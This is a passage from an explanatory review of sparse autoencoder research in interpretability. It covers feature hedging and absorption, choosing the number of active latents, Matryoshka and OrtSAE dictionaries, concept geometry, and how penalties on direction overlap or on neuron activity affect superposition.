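With θ = 0, the latent matches "animal" exactly, and the error is 0.05 because the reconstruction lacks the dog part. The error reaches its minimum of 0.038 at about 13°, where the direction is 0.97a + 0.23d. The tilted latent represents other animals slightly worse but recovers some of the dog part for every dog. When Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on features with these frequencies, the latent's component along the second feature was also about a quarter of its component along the first.

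A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help here, because "dog" never occurs without "animal", so mixing some "dog" into the "animal" latent doesn't make it fire more often. If the second feature sometimes occurs alone but is more likely alongside the first, a strong enough penalty can prevent the mixing. If the two features are negatively correlated, the latent learns a negative amount of the second, and a stronger penalty makes no difference.

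With two latents, the SAE learned both features correctly in the last two cases. But for animals and dogs, a second latent leads to absorption. Widening a narrow dictionary therefore replaces hedging with feature splitting, composition and absorption.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it alongside an unchanged copy. If an old latent's decoder direction included a component of a feature that had no latent of its own, it should lose that component once the feature gets one. Absorption would change the old latent's encoder but not its decoder. On Gemma-2-2B, the old latents' decoder directions moved most in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. The movement was still greater than chance at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested.

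In one case, a new latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most had responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

### The wrong number of active latents

Mixing can also occur when a dictionary has a latent for every feature, if too few latents are allowed to fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained BatchTopK SAEs on 50 perpendicular features with random correlations. An average of 11 features were active on each input. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all 50 features correctly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, and with an L0 of 18, many latents were correct but others were not.

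An SAE that can use only five latents at a time has to leave out more than half of the active features. Each latent that fires can partly make up for this by including a little of the features that usually accompany its own and subtracting a little of those that rarely do. Negative correlations are very common in language, so a latent for French poetry could end up with a meaningless negative component of a "Harry Potter" feature.

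At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features. Training therefore moves away from the correct dictionary even when it starts there. In a smaller test with an average of two active features, lowering L0 to 1.8 was enough to cause this shift.

When L0 is too high, mixed directions can survive because the loose limit weakens the preference for sparse codes that favours the correct dictionary. This is easier to repair than an L0 that is too low. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and gradually moved to 11 recovered the true features, whereas one that started at 2 never fully did.

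These results weaken the common practice of plotting SAEs' reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lower error, as in the tests of Gated and TopK SAEs. When L0 is below the true value, a mixed dictionary has lower error than the correct one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing L0 by measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions. Latents that contain pieces of the same features overlap more, and in the toy model the overlap was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B, the L0 chosen this way was close to the one where sparse probing worked best, and the results implied that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

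However, one L0 may not suit every feature. In the first-letter tests, the best latents for many letters appeared at an L0 of about 30 to 50, while those for rare letters such as "z" appeared at the lowest L0. A real model's features may also overlap, as "December" and "Christmas" did in Prieto and colleagues' experiments, so the dictionary with the least overlap is not necessarily the most accurate.

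### No dictionary size is canonical

If one width avoided all these distortions, researchers could use it as the standard. Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs can provide a canonical set of units, which would have to be unique, complete, and atomic (no unit can be divided into smaller ones). Their main tests used eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small.

One test of completeness, called stitching, inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A latent that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates information the smaller SAE already had, which is then counted twice. Latents whose cosine similarity to every direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 usually improved the reconstruction. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were new compared with the SAE half its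 size, including one for the phrase "make sure". According to Shi and colleagues, adding all such latents reduces squared error by about 10%.

The remaining latents could replace similar ones in the smaller SAE, and fewer latents were then typically active at a time. Some resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, which suggested that they were combinations of those latents.

Leask and colleagues measured composition by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE rebuilds each latent's direction from a few "meta-latents". If the original directions were unrelated, a small set of meta-latents would explain little of their variance. With 2,304 meta-latents and about four active per direction, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in 49,152 directions.

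Many of the meta-latents were interpretable. For example, the latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital "E". A language model given only descriptions of a latent's meta-latents could pick the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of smaller SAEs trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Some latents in larger SAEs therefore seem to combine features that smaller SAEs represent separately.

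The meta-SAE results are good evidence that the latents' directions share parts, but weaker evidence that the latents don't match the model's own features. Shi and colleagues point out that the meta-SAE reconstructs only decoder weights, without testing activations or interventions on the model. A model could have an Einstein feature whose direction lies close to that of "science", and the meta-SAE would still break it down in the same way.

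Latents were more consistent between SAEs of the same size. Leask and colleagues trained two SAEs with 3,072 latents each from different random starting weights, and 94% of the latents in one matched a latent in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is loose, since it counts directions up to about 45° apart as matches. The researchers recommend trying several sizes and choosing the best one for the task, although they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

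### Nesting small dictionaries inside large ones

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, try to combine the advantages of several sizes in one dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues order the latents and require the first few to reconstruct the activations without help from the rest. If ĥ_s is the reconstruction from only the first s latents, the loss is

L = Σ_s |h − ĥ_s|²

plus the usual term for reviving dead latents. Their main SAEs had 65,536 latents and used five values of s: 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The earliest latents contribute to all five reconstructions, which favours general features. Later latents can be more specific.

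The animal example shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the inner dictionary contains only the "animal" latent and the outer one adds "dog". On a dog input, a + d, the inner reconstruction has a squared error of 1 if the "animal" latent fires and 2 if it does not. Absorption still uses one fewer active latent, but it raises the inner error from 1 to 2.

In a toy model with a tree of general and specific features, a standard SAE absorbed the general ones, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered nearly all the true directions. Bussmann and colleagues then compared Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, at an average of 40 active latents:

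| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Explained variance | 70% | 72% |

In a separate comparison, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka SAE's directions, compared with 55% for the BatchTopK SAE, which suggests that the Matryoshka directions are less composite. Matryoshka SAEs were also better at isolating individual concepts. Most of their scores stayed level or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while those of other designs often fell.

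The five reconstructions increased training time by about 50%. Giving more weight to the full dictionary improved the language model's performance on the reconstructed activations but brought back some absorption. On models trained to play board games, where researchers can check latents against known properties of the board, Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage and did somewhat worse when many latents were active.

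Hedging is a less visible problem. The inner dictionaries are narrow, so training pushes them to mix features, as it does in any narrow SAE. In the animal example, the inner latent would reduce its error by tilting towards "dog". Chanin and colleagues found that hedging and absorption can partly cancel, because hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some.

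One variant of the Matryoshka SAE gives each level's loss an adjustable weight. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level produced almost perfect latents. Much higher weights led to hedging, and a weight of zero led to absorption. On Gemma-2-2B, making each level's weight about 0.75 times that of the next larger level improved several scores over both standard SAEs and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs. However, a single weight can't always balance every pair of features, so some hedging and absorption remain.

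*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or levels of sparsity. Shi and colleagues caution that the nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance, so finding one in the latents does not show that the model uses it. Nesting also does not directly prevent overlap between latents at the same level. OrtSAE, another variant, penalizes similar decoder directions to reduce this overlap.

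## Penalizing overlap between directions

Absorption and composition both produce latents whose directions overlap. In the animal example, the absorbing latent's direction, a + d, has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with a, although the true directions, a and d, are perpendicular. In the dictionary of nine colour-shape combinations, if the colours and shapes are perpendicular and equally strong, two latents that share a colour or a shape have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A training penalty on overlap would favour the true features in both cases.

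The most basic version adds up the squared overlaps of all pairs of directions:

P = Σ_{i≠j} (w_i·w_j)²

The overlap penalty is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of the directions' Gram matrix. If every direction has length 1, the penalty cannot be zero when there are more directions than dimensions.

### How low the total can go

For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, where d ≥ m, the penalty is at least d²/m − d. The Gram matrix has d ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to d, and at most m of them are non-zero. The sum of its squared entries equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when m eigenvalues all equal d/m. That minimum is m(d/m)² = d²/m, and subtracting the d diagonal ones gives d²/m − d. Welch proved this bound in 1974. Averaging it over all pairs gives the lower bound on the largest overlap stated earlier.

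For five directions in two dimensions, the minimum sum of squared overlaps is 25/2 − 5 = 7.5. The pentagon already reaches it, because each direction's squared overlaps with the other four add up to 1.5. The penalty therefore cannot separate the five features any further, no matter how much weight it has in training.

The penalty is also the same for the pentagon as for some much worse arrangements. Three directions at steps of 120° plus two directions perpendicular to each other also give 7.5, whatever the angle between the two groups. A direction from one group can even coincide with one from the other, which makes those two features indistinguishable.

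If the directions can also change length, training can lower the penalty more easily by shrinking them. Halving every length divides the penalty by 16. Shrinking three of the five directions to zero and making the other two perpendicular brings it to zero, but the layer then no longer represents three of its features. In an SAE, latents can fire more strongly to make up for shorter decoder columns, so shrinking the columns need not affect the reconstruction. Training can avoid this by fixing the lengths or by penalizing cosine similarities, which don't depend on length.

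### Near-duplicates in a large dictionary

The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions. For a dictionary of 65,536 directions, the minimum sum of squared overlaps is about 1.8 million, counting each pair twice, which gives a typical (root-mean-square) overlap of 0.020. Random directions have a typical overlap of 0.021, so even the best possible arrangement would reduce overlap only slightly.

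The closest pairs of latents, however, overlap more than random directions would. In a BatchTopK SAE that Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) trained for *OrtSAE*, latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.354 with their nearest neighbour in the dictionary. For the same number of random directions, the average would be about 0.09.

A neighbour with an overlap of 0.354 hardly affects the basic penalty. It adds only 0.125 to a latent's sum of squared overlaps with the other latents, which is at least 27 on average. Removing near-duplicates therefore requires a penalty that targets them specifically.

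### Penalizing the nearest neighbour

Before OrtSAE, a forum proposal suggested training SAEs with an orthogonality penalty that adds up the absolute cosine similarities of all pairs of feature directions. It also suggested using the penalty as a test, since reconstruction should get much worse if true features are far from perpendicular. In a quick trial on a one-layer model, a related penalty lowered the reconstruction score only from 0.846 to 0.828, at about the same sparsity. The proposal's main practical problem was the number of pairs, which grows with the square of the dictionary size.

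OrtSAE adds its penalty to a BatchTopK SAE. At each step, training divides the latents at random into K chunks, C₁ to C_K, and computes

L_orth = (1/K) Σ_k (1/|C_k|) Σ_{i in C_k} (max_{j in C_k, j≠i} cos(D_i, D_j))²

The penalty is the squared cosine similarity between each latent and its most similar neighbour within its chunk, averaged over all latents. It is multiplied by a weight γ of 0.25 and added to the loss. Squaring concentrates the penalty on the most similar pairs. The cosine keeps its sign, so latents that point in opposite directions incur no penalty.

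Korznikov and colleagues used eight chunks of 8,192 latents, which reduces the pairs to compare from about 2.1 billion to 270 million. With the chunk size fixed, doubling the dictionary doubles the number of comparisons instead of quadrupling it. Two near-duplicates land in the same chunk only about one time in eight, but the chunks change at every step, so training eventually penalizes most such pairs.

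Computing the penalty only at every fifth step, with five times the weight, worked about as well as computing it at every step. Training then took 11% longer than for a plain BatchTopK SAE, or 4% longer with 64 smaller chunks. The Matryoshka SAE took 15% longer in the same comparison, well below the 50% that Bussmann and colleagues reported. Smaller chunks weaken the penalty, however, because more near-duplicates end up in different chunks. Going from 4 chunks to 64 raised the average nearest-neighbour similarity from 0.10 to 0.20 and the absorption rate from 0.15 to 0.20.

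### Results beside other SAEs

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and 500 million tokens of web text. Korznikov and colleagues then repeated the comparison on layer 20 of the same model and layer 20 of Llama-3-8B, with an average of 70 active latents:

| Model and SAE | Explained variance | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Composition | Absorption | Removal of misleading cues |
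|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 | 0.308 |
| Gemma, Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 | 0.385 |
| Gemma, OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 | 0.322 |
| Llama, BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.461 | 0.148 | 0.103 |
| Llama, Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.323 | 0.022 | 0.191 |
| Llama, OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.316 | 0.070 | 0.151 |

Composition is the share of variance in the decoder directions that a meta-SAE explains, so lower is better. The last column measures how well switching off a few latents removes a misleading cue from a classifier, such as gender from a profession classifier, and higher is better.

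On both models, OrtSAE cut absorption by more than half compared with BatchTopK and reconstructed activations almost as well. Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than OrtSAE, even though they had slightly more overlap between neighbours. They also removed misleading cues better, but explained less variance.

On layer 12, a language model could explain OrtSAE's latents as well as those of the other designs, and a few OrtSAE latents could detect a concept equally well. Replacing Gemma's activations with reconstructions also had nearly the same effect on its predictions. With 70 active latents, the replacement raised Gemma's loss from 2.453 to 2.532 for OrtSAE and 2.531 for BatchTopK.

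Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, trained OrtSAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B as a baseline for their own method. As in the earlier results, it preserved reconstruction quality but had more absorption than Matryoshka SAEs. Jin and colleagues argue that OrtSAE addresses absorption only indirectly, because the penalty concerns only the decoder's geometry, while absorption concerns which latents fire. They also argue that applying the same penalty to every latent can push new or rare ones away from valid directions before they have settled.

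The animal example shows why such a penalty might reduce absorption without ending it. Under partial absorption, the "dog" column changes from d to d + δa. If dogs appear in 5% of inputs, this lowers the average L1 penalty, which has weight λ, by 0.05λδ. The squared cosine similarity between the two columns is δ²/(1 + δ²), which grows much more slowly than δ when δ is small, so a little absorption always lowers the total loss. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.25, the best value of δ in this two-latent dictionary is about 0.1, compared with 1 without the orthogonality penalty.

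OrtSAE limits the number of active latents instead of using an L1 penalty, so the calculation does not apply to it exactly. But with either method, the benefit of absorption depends on how often the specific feature occurs, while the orthogonality penalty ignores frequency. The orthogonality penalty should therefore affect absorption by common features least and rare latents most, which is consistent with Jin and colleagues' concern.

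### Improvements that follow from the penalty itself

Some of OrtSAE's gains are weak evidence that it has found better features. Nearest-neighbour similarity falls because training minimizes almost exactly that quantity. The composition score depends only on decoder directions, so it tends to fall as their overlap does. The clustering coefficient is also computed entirely from the decoder. It measures how often a latent's neighbours, meaning latents with similar directions, are also neighbours of each other.

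Korznikov and colleagues also counted a latent as unique if its cosine similarity with every latent in another SAE was below 0.2. By this measure, 9% of OrtSAE's latents were unique, compared with 1.5% for BatchTopK. But a random direction would almost always count as unique, because its cosine similarity with the nearest of 65,536 other random directions would be about 0.09. The count would support the claim of new features only if the unique latents were also interpretable, and the interpretability scores came from a random sample of 1,000 latents, most of which would not be unique.

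The absorption rate is better evidence, since it depends on when latents fire. The improvement in removing misleading cues is too, although it was small on Gemma. Explained variance also matters, because random directions would do well on all the geometric measures but reconstruct the activations badly. It was nearly unchanged, so BatchTopK's near-duplicates were mostly unnecessary for reconstruction, though OrtSAE's directions may still not be the true ones.

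Korznikov and colleagues give examples of how the penalty splits latents. A BatchTopK latent that fires on the word "Queen" is close to a sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles. Another, for "jaw", splits into latents for "jaw", for the mouth, and for the letters "aw". They looked only at latents that could be rebuilt from OrtSAE latents with a cosine similarity above 0.95, so the examples don't show how often latents can be split this way.

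Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the overlap between decoder directions as a guide to the right number of active latents. A penalty that lowers this overlap would also make it a less reliable guide.

### Should related features be perpendicular?

An orthogonality penalty discourages any overlap between the directions for "animal" and "dog". Whether that overlap is an error depends on which vector counts as the "dog" direction. If the activation for a dog is a + d, where a is along the "animal" direction and d is perpendicular to it, the "dog" direction could be d, which doesn't overlap with "animal", or a + d, which does.

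In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this relationship in 44 vision and language models. They represented each concept by the average activation over its examples. The average cosine similarity between a concept, such as "dog", and its parent, such as "mammal", was about 0.72. The difference between the two vectors was approximately perpendicular to the parent. Two siblings' differences from their shared parent had a cosine similarity of about −0.30, so they pointed partly in opposite directions.

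The figure of 0.72 is close to the 0.71 between a and a + d. An average over dogs includes whatever dogs share with other animals, so the result fits a model with perpendicular features for "animal" and for what is specific to dogs. It fits equally well with a model that has a single "dog" direction overlapping with "animal".

The pattern may also come from the statistics of language. A theory by Park and colleagues predicts that a child concept's vector equals its parent's plus a nearly perpendicular addition. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reports the same pattern in vectors fitted only to how often words occur together. The pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled the parent concepts.

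*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports a different result for mathematical concepts. It tests two language models with the method of Park and colleagues, which looks for the direction that best separates a concept's texts from all others. The cosine similarity between the parent's vector and the child-minus-parent difference should have been zero, but it was about −0.67, close to the −0.70 for unrelated concepts. If the vectors have equal length, −0.67 means that the cosine similarity between parent and child was only about 0.1, so those two vectors were nearly perpendicular. Whether the parent's vector is perpendicular to the difference therefore depends on how researchers estimate a concept's vector, and perhaps on the subject matter.

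Even with known features, the choice of dictionary can depend on how the features are defined. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) generate data in which every child direction is v + αr_i, where v is the parent direction and the r_i are perpendicular to it and to each other. With α = 1, each child has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the parent and 0.5 with its siblings. Two dictionaries can reconstruct every input perfectly. One has a latent for each child direction and needs k active latents for an input with k children. The other has v and the r_i as separate latents, which removes the overlap but requires k + 1 active latents.

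A sparsity penalty favours the first dictionary, while an orthogonality penalty favours the second. Researchers can't tell from the activations alone which one matches the model, so they would have to find out whether later layers use the parent component separately. An orthogonality penalty would also penalise the useful overlap that Prieto and colleagues found between correlated features.

A less strict requirement might avoid some of these conflicts. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the Matching Pursuit SAE of Costa and colleagues, which keeps parent features perpendicular to child features but does not require every pair to be perpendicular. In a toy hierarchy with correlations within and between levels, the Matching Pursuit SAE learned the structure faithfully, while BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs could not fully reconstruct it.

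OrtSAE still lacks a good test on data with known features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests four SAE designs on 3,200 known features, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests five on a larger synthetic dataset. Neither paper includes an SAE with an orthogonality penalty, and Zhang and colleagues did not test one on their hierarchical data either. It is therefore unknown how often the penalty moves latents towards the true directions rather than away from them.

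### Fitting the language model to the dictionary

Researchers can also make a model use a chosen set of directions instead of looking for the ones it already uses. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) did this in *Superposition Without Interference?*, aiming to change one concept inside a model without disturbing others. Their method combines training and later analysis, like the third route that Elhage and colleagues proposed.

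They began with a trained TopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and 20 active at a time, and proceeded in two steps:

1. Train the SAE further on math problems, with a penalty on the squared dot products between decoder columns.
2. Freeze the decoder, insert the SAE after layer 13 of the model's 26 layers, and train the model around it to predict the text.

In the second step, all output from the first 13 layers must pass through the SAE. Training adjusts the SAE's encoder and uses low-rank adaptation to make small corrections to the attention weights. The later layers then receive only combinations of the frozen dictionary's columns, so the dictionary is no longer just an estimate of the directions in the model. But this training changes the model, so what researchers learn from it may not apply to the original.

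To save computation, Miller and colleagues applied the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen latents at each step. A given pair of latents is in the sample about once in 4,100 steps, compared with once in eight for OrtSAE. The penalty also covers all overlaps equally instead of concentrating on nearest neighbours. For directions of length 1, the Welch bound keeps the penalty's average over samples from falling below about 219, although the penalty could be zero on a single sample.

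### A bound on side effects

Miller and colleagues support the penalty with a theorem about interference. If someone raises latent j by δ and then reads all the latents back with dot products, the reading of every other latent i changes by δ(D_i·D_j), when it should not change.

The theorem compares the model's actual output probabilities after such a change with the ones it would produce without interference. If K random latents out of n are active, with independent values of mean zero and variance σ², the expected squared difference, averaged over the choice of latent j, is at most

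½ |A|² (n − 1) μ (Kσ² + δ²)

Here μ is the mean squared overlap between latents, A is the matrix that turns latent values into output scores, and |A| is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. The term with Kσ² comes from interference that existed before the change, and the term with δ² comes from the change. Reducing overlap lowers both terms.

The bound gives a reason to reduce overlap but may have little bearing on a particular model. With 65,536 latents in 2,304 dimensions, (n − 1)μ is at least 27, even in the best possible dictionary. For an average latent, the squared side effects on all the other readings therefore add up to at least 27 times the square of the intended change. Each side effect is about 2% of the intended change, and a TopK rule would discard most of them, but the theorem assumes plain dot products with no such rule. In a simulation with 12 directions in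 eight dimensions, less overlap did reduce the errors, though Miller and colleagues note that the bounds were not tight.

### Swapping names in math problems

Miller and colleagues trained four versions, one without a penalty and three with penalty weights of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. Overlap decreased as the penalty weight increased. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, did not differ significantly between versions.

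For the main test, they found 12 latents that each stood for a male first name and chose 30 GSM8K problems about men or boys. Whenever a name's latent fired, they switched it off and activated another name's latent. Testing every combination gave 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 cases. All versions of the model almost always dropped the old name, but they used the new one in 74.9% of cases with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without a penalty. Accuracy on the problems again stayed about the same.

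In one case, "Mike" was replaced with a latent that responds to aquariums. The model wrote its solution about "Aquaman" and still got the right answer, 624 pages.

The gain in name swaps is substantial, but the evidence that it comes from reduced interference is mixed. Miller and colleagues also compared the text before and after each swap, since a clean swap should change only the name. The text kept 76.3% of its original wording without a penalty, 74.6% and 73.0% with the two weaker penalties, and 77.3% with the strongest. The mix of active latents also changed more with the weaker penalties than without one. If less overlap steadily reduced side effects, the weaker penalties should have helped a little.

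Miller and colleagues also trained only one SAE for each penalty weight. The error bars reflect variation between test cases, so they don't measure how much the results would differ if the training were repeated. Stable accuracy is an easy standard to meet, because a person's name has no effect on the answer to a math problem. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test changes to concepts that the answer depends on.

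Tests with other concepts gave partial support. In the animal swaps, the strongest penalty raised accuracy from 62.8% to 72.5%, but the new animal appeared about equally often with and without it. Locations rarely appeared in the answers because there was little reason to mention them in the solutions. On Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model, the correct new name again appeared more often under stricter penalties, and the old name disappeared more often.

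The strongest penalty also reduced the number of latents in use by about a third. Miller and colleagues suggest this is an inherent effect of strict orthogonality. The lost latents may have included some that represented real features as well as duplicates. The remaining latents were about as easy to explain as those in the version without a penalty.

### Less overlap through robust training

Overlap can also fall without an explicit penalty. Adversarial training trains a network on inputs with small changes chosen to cause as much error as possible. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), by Gorton and Lewis, reports that this reduces superposition in toy models. They suggest that these changes exploit the interference between overlapping features.

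In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Adversarial training made the models represent fewer features, which left fewer directions to overlap. In a second experiment, 30 features were strong, with values up to 6, and 70 were weak, with values up to 0.2. The adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity tested. Models with ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

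The experiment's design makes this outcome likely. Elimadi set the size of the attacks to a tenth of the average length of the input vector, which is more than 1 in this data, so an attack could easily overwhelm a weak feature. Still, the result shows that lower overlap can mean lost features, as when a penalty on dot products shrinks some directions to zero. That would be a setback for someone who wants a complete list of a model's features.

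Results in larger networks are less consistent. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to estimate how adversarial training changes the number of features that image classifiers represent, in networks ranging from a single layer to the 18-layer ResNet-18. The number fell in some networks and rose in others, and networks with more capacity were more likely to gain features.

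## Penalizing units that fire together

An orthogonality penalty compares directions and ignores when the units with those directions are active. Other penalties act on the activations themselves, whether of a network's neurons or an SAE's latents. Three kinds are easy to confuse:

| Penalty on | What it adds to the training loss |
|---|---|
| Total activity (L1) | the sum of all absolute activations, averaged over inputs |
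| Correlation | the squared correlation between two units' activations, summed over pairs |
| Joint firing | the share of inputs on which two units are both active, summed over pairs |

The share of inputs on which two units both fire changes in jumps, so training would need a smooth substitute for the joint-firing penalty, such as the average product of the two units' absolute activations.

### How L1 removes superposition

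In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, an L1 penalty on the hidden activations removed superposition and raised the loss. The penalty pushes features to line up with individual neurons, because a feature of strength 1 adds 1 to the penalty if its direction lies along one neuron's axis, but 1.41 if it is split evenly between two. Every stored feature also adds to the penalty, so training drops those that reduce the loss too little to make up for it.

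Take the earlier pair of on-off features that share one dimension as opposites, each active on 10% of inputs. Suppose that errors on the second feature count half as much as errors on the first, and that both directions keep a length of 1. The model could also store only the first feature, or neither. The total loss is the reconstruction error plus λ times the average activity:

| Stored features | Error | Average activity | Total at λ = 0.3 | Total at λ = 0.6 | Total at λ = 1.2 |
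|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.015 | 0.18 | 0.069 | 0.123 | 0.231 |
| First only | 0.050 | 0.10 | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.170 |
| Neither | 0.150 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

At λ = 0.3, sharing the dimension is still best. At 0.6, it is best to store only the first feature, which ends the superposition but more than triples the error. At 1.2, it is best to store nothing. Elhage and colleagues similarly interpret the penalty as removing features below some level of importance, especially those not aligned with a neuron.

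If the two features are equally important, no value of λ in this example makes it best to keep just one. It is best to keep both when λ is below 1 and neither when λ is above 1.

Elhage and colleagues expected a weak penalty to reduce superposition slightly while barely raising the loss, because training settles on an amount of superposition where small changes have little effect on the loss.

### Uncorrelated neurons can still be mixed

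A correlation penalty can fail to detect neurons that mix features. Suppose f₁ and f₂ are independent features with equal variance. A layer could give each feature its own neuron or mix them with the earlier 45° rotation, which gives the neurons the values 0.71(f₁ − f₂) and 0.71(f₁ + f₂). The covariance of the mixed neurons is half the difference between the variances of f₁ and f₂, which is zero, so the penalty is zero in both cases.

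| | One feature per neuron | Rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the neurons | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs on which both neurons fire | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Average total activity | 0.10 | 0.14 |

With one feature per neuron, both neurons fire only when both features are present, which happens on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of inputs. After the rotation, either feature activates both neurons, so both fire on 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of inputs, assuming the features vary in strength and so almost never cancel exactly. A joint-firing penalty therefore strongly favours separate neurons, and L1 favours them less strongly. A correlation penalty is zero in both cases, as it is for any rotation of any number of independent features with equal variance.

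The neurons in this example can have negative values. A ReLU would set the first neuron to zero whenever f₂ is larger than f₁. Both neurons would then fire on about 4.9% of inputs, and their correlation would rise to about two thirds. A correlation penalty applied after the ReLU can therefore detect some mixtures that it would miss if applied before the ReLU.

### Features that belong together

Related features also fire together when every feature has its own unit. In the earlier example, animals appear in 25% of inputs and dogs in 5%, and every dog is an animal. An SAE can learn the true features or absorb "animal" into the "dog" latent:

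| | True features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which both latents fire | 5% | 0% |
| Correlation between the latents | 0.40 | −0.11 |
| Average total activity | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Absorption lowers all three penalties. A joint-firing penalty would separate the rotated neurons, but for the same reason it should also push an SAE towards absorption.

This argument rests on a two-feature example, and there is little direct evidence for it. The toy experiments on absorption support it for L1, and the forum post *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* adds that when two features only sometimes occur together, absorption depends on the strength of the sparsity penalty. A direct test of the joint-firing penalty would be to train the same SAE with and without it on data with known features, some independent and some hierarchical, and compare how many features each version recovers. Nobody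 appears to have published such a test. The closest experiments penalize correlation, similar directions, or the activity of each unit on its own.

### SoLU

An early attempt to discourage mixed neurons changed the activation function instead of the loss. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, was meant to reduce superposition in transformers. It multiplies each neuron's input by that neuron's share of the layer's softmax:

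SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The shares add to 1, and the largest inputs receive most of the total. For three neurons with inputs of 4, 0 and 0, the outputs are 3.86, 0 and 0. If the second input also rises to 4, the first two outputs are 1.98 each. A feature spread over several neurons therefore produces a weaker output than one concentrated in a single neuron. But layer normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard spread, can restore much of the lost strength if it is applied next.

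In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) added SoLU followed by layer normalization to small image classifiers. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten categories, fell by nearly 50% in networks built from MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3 blocks, but by about 1% with ConvNeXt blocks. They conclude that the MobileNet designs depend on interference and ConvNeXt does not.

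The accuracy loss doesn't establish this, because SoLU could disrupt training in other ways. The type of normalization also made a large difference. With layer normalization instead of batch normalization, the loss in the MobileNet-style blocks was 17%.

Hollard and colleagues also measured the overlap between feature maps, the outputs of a layer's image filters. In MobileNetV3, the maps were mostly close to perpendicular without SoLU and overlapped more when SoLU was used, the opposite of its intended effect. This may be because, when two features still share a neuron, SoLU makes the neuron's response to both together larger than the sum of its responses to each alone.

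### Decorrelation in a small language model

The essay *Training for Interpretability* tests several penalties directly on the neurons of a six-layer transformer with about 30 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. The essay measures polysemanticity by how evenly a neuron's activity is spread over different categories of context.

| Training method | Change in polysemanticity | Increase in perplexity (baseline 19.8) |
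|---|---|---|
| Correlation penalty | about +15% | about 1.5 |
| L1 penalty | about −5% | about 3 |
| Penalty on the polysemanticity measure | about −20% | about 0.5 |
| Only the top 10% of neurons active | about −30% | about 0.7 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The correlation penalty reduced the correlation between neurons by about 40%, as intended, but the neurons became more polysemantic. This can happen because, as the rotation example shows, neurons can be uncorrelated and still respond to the same mixture of features.

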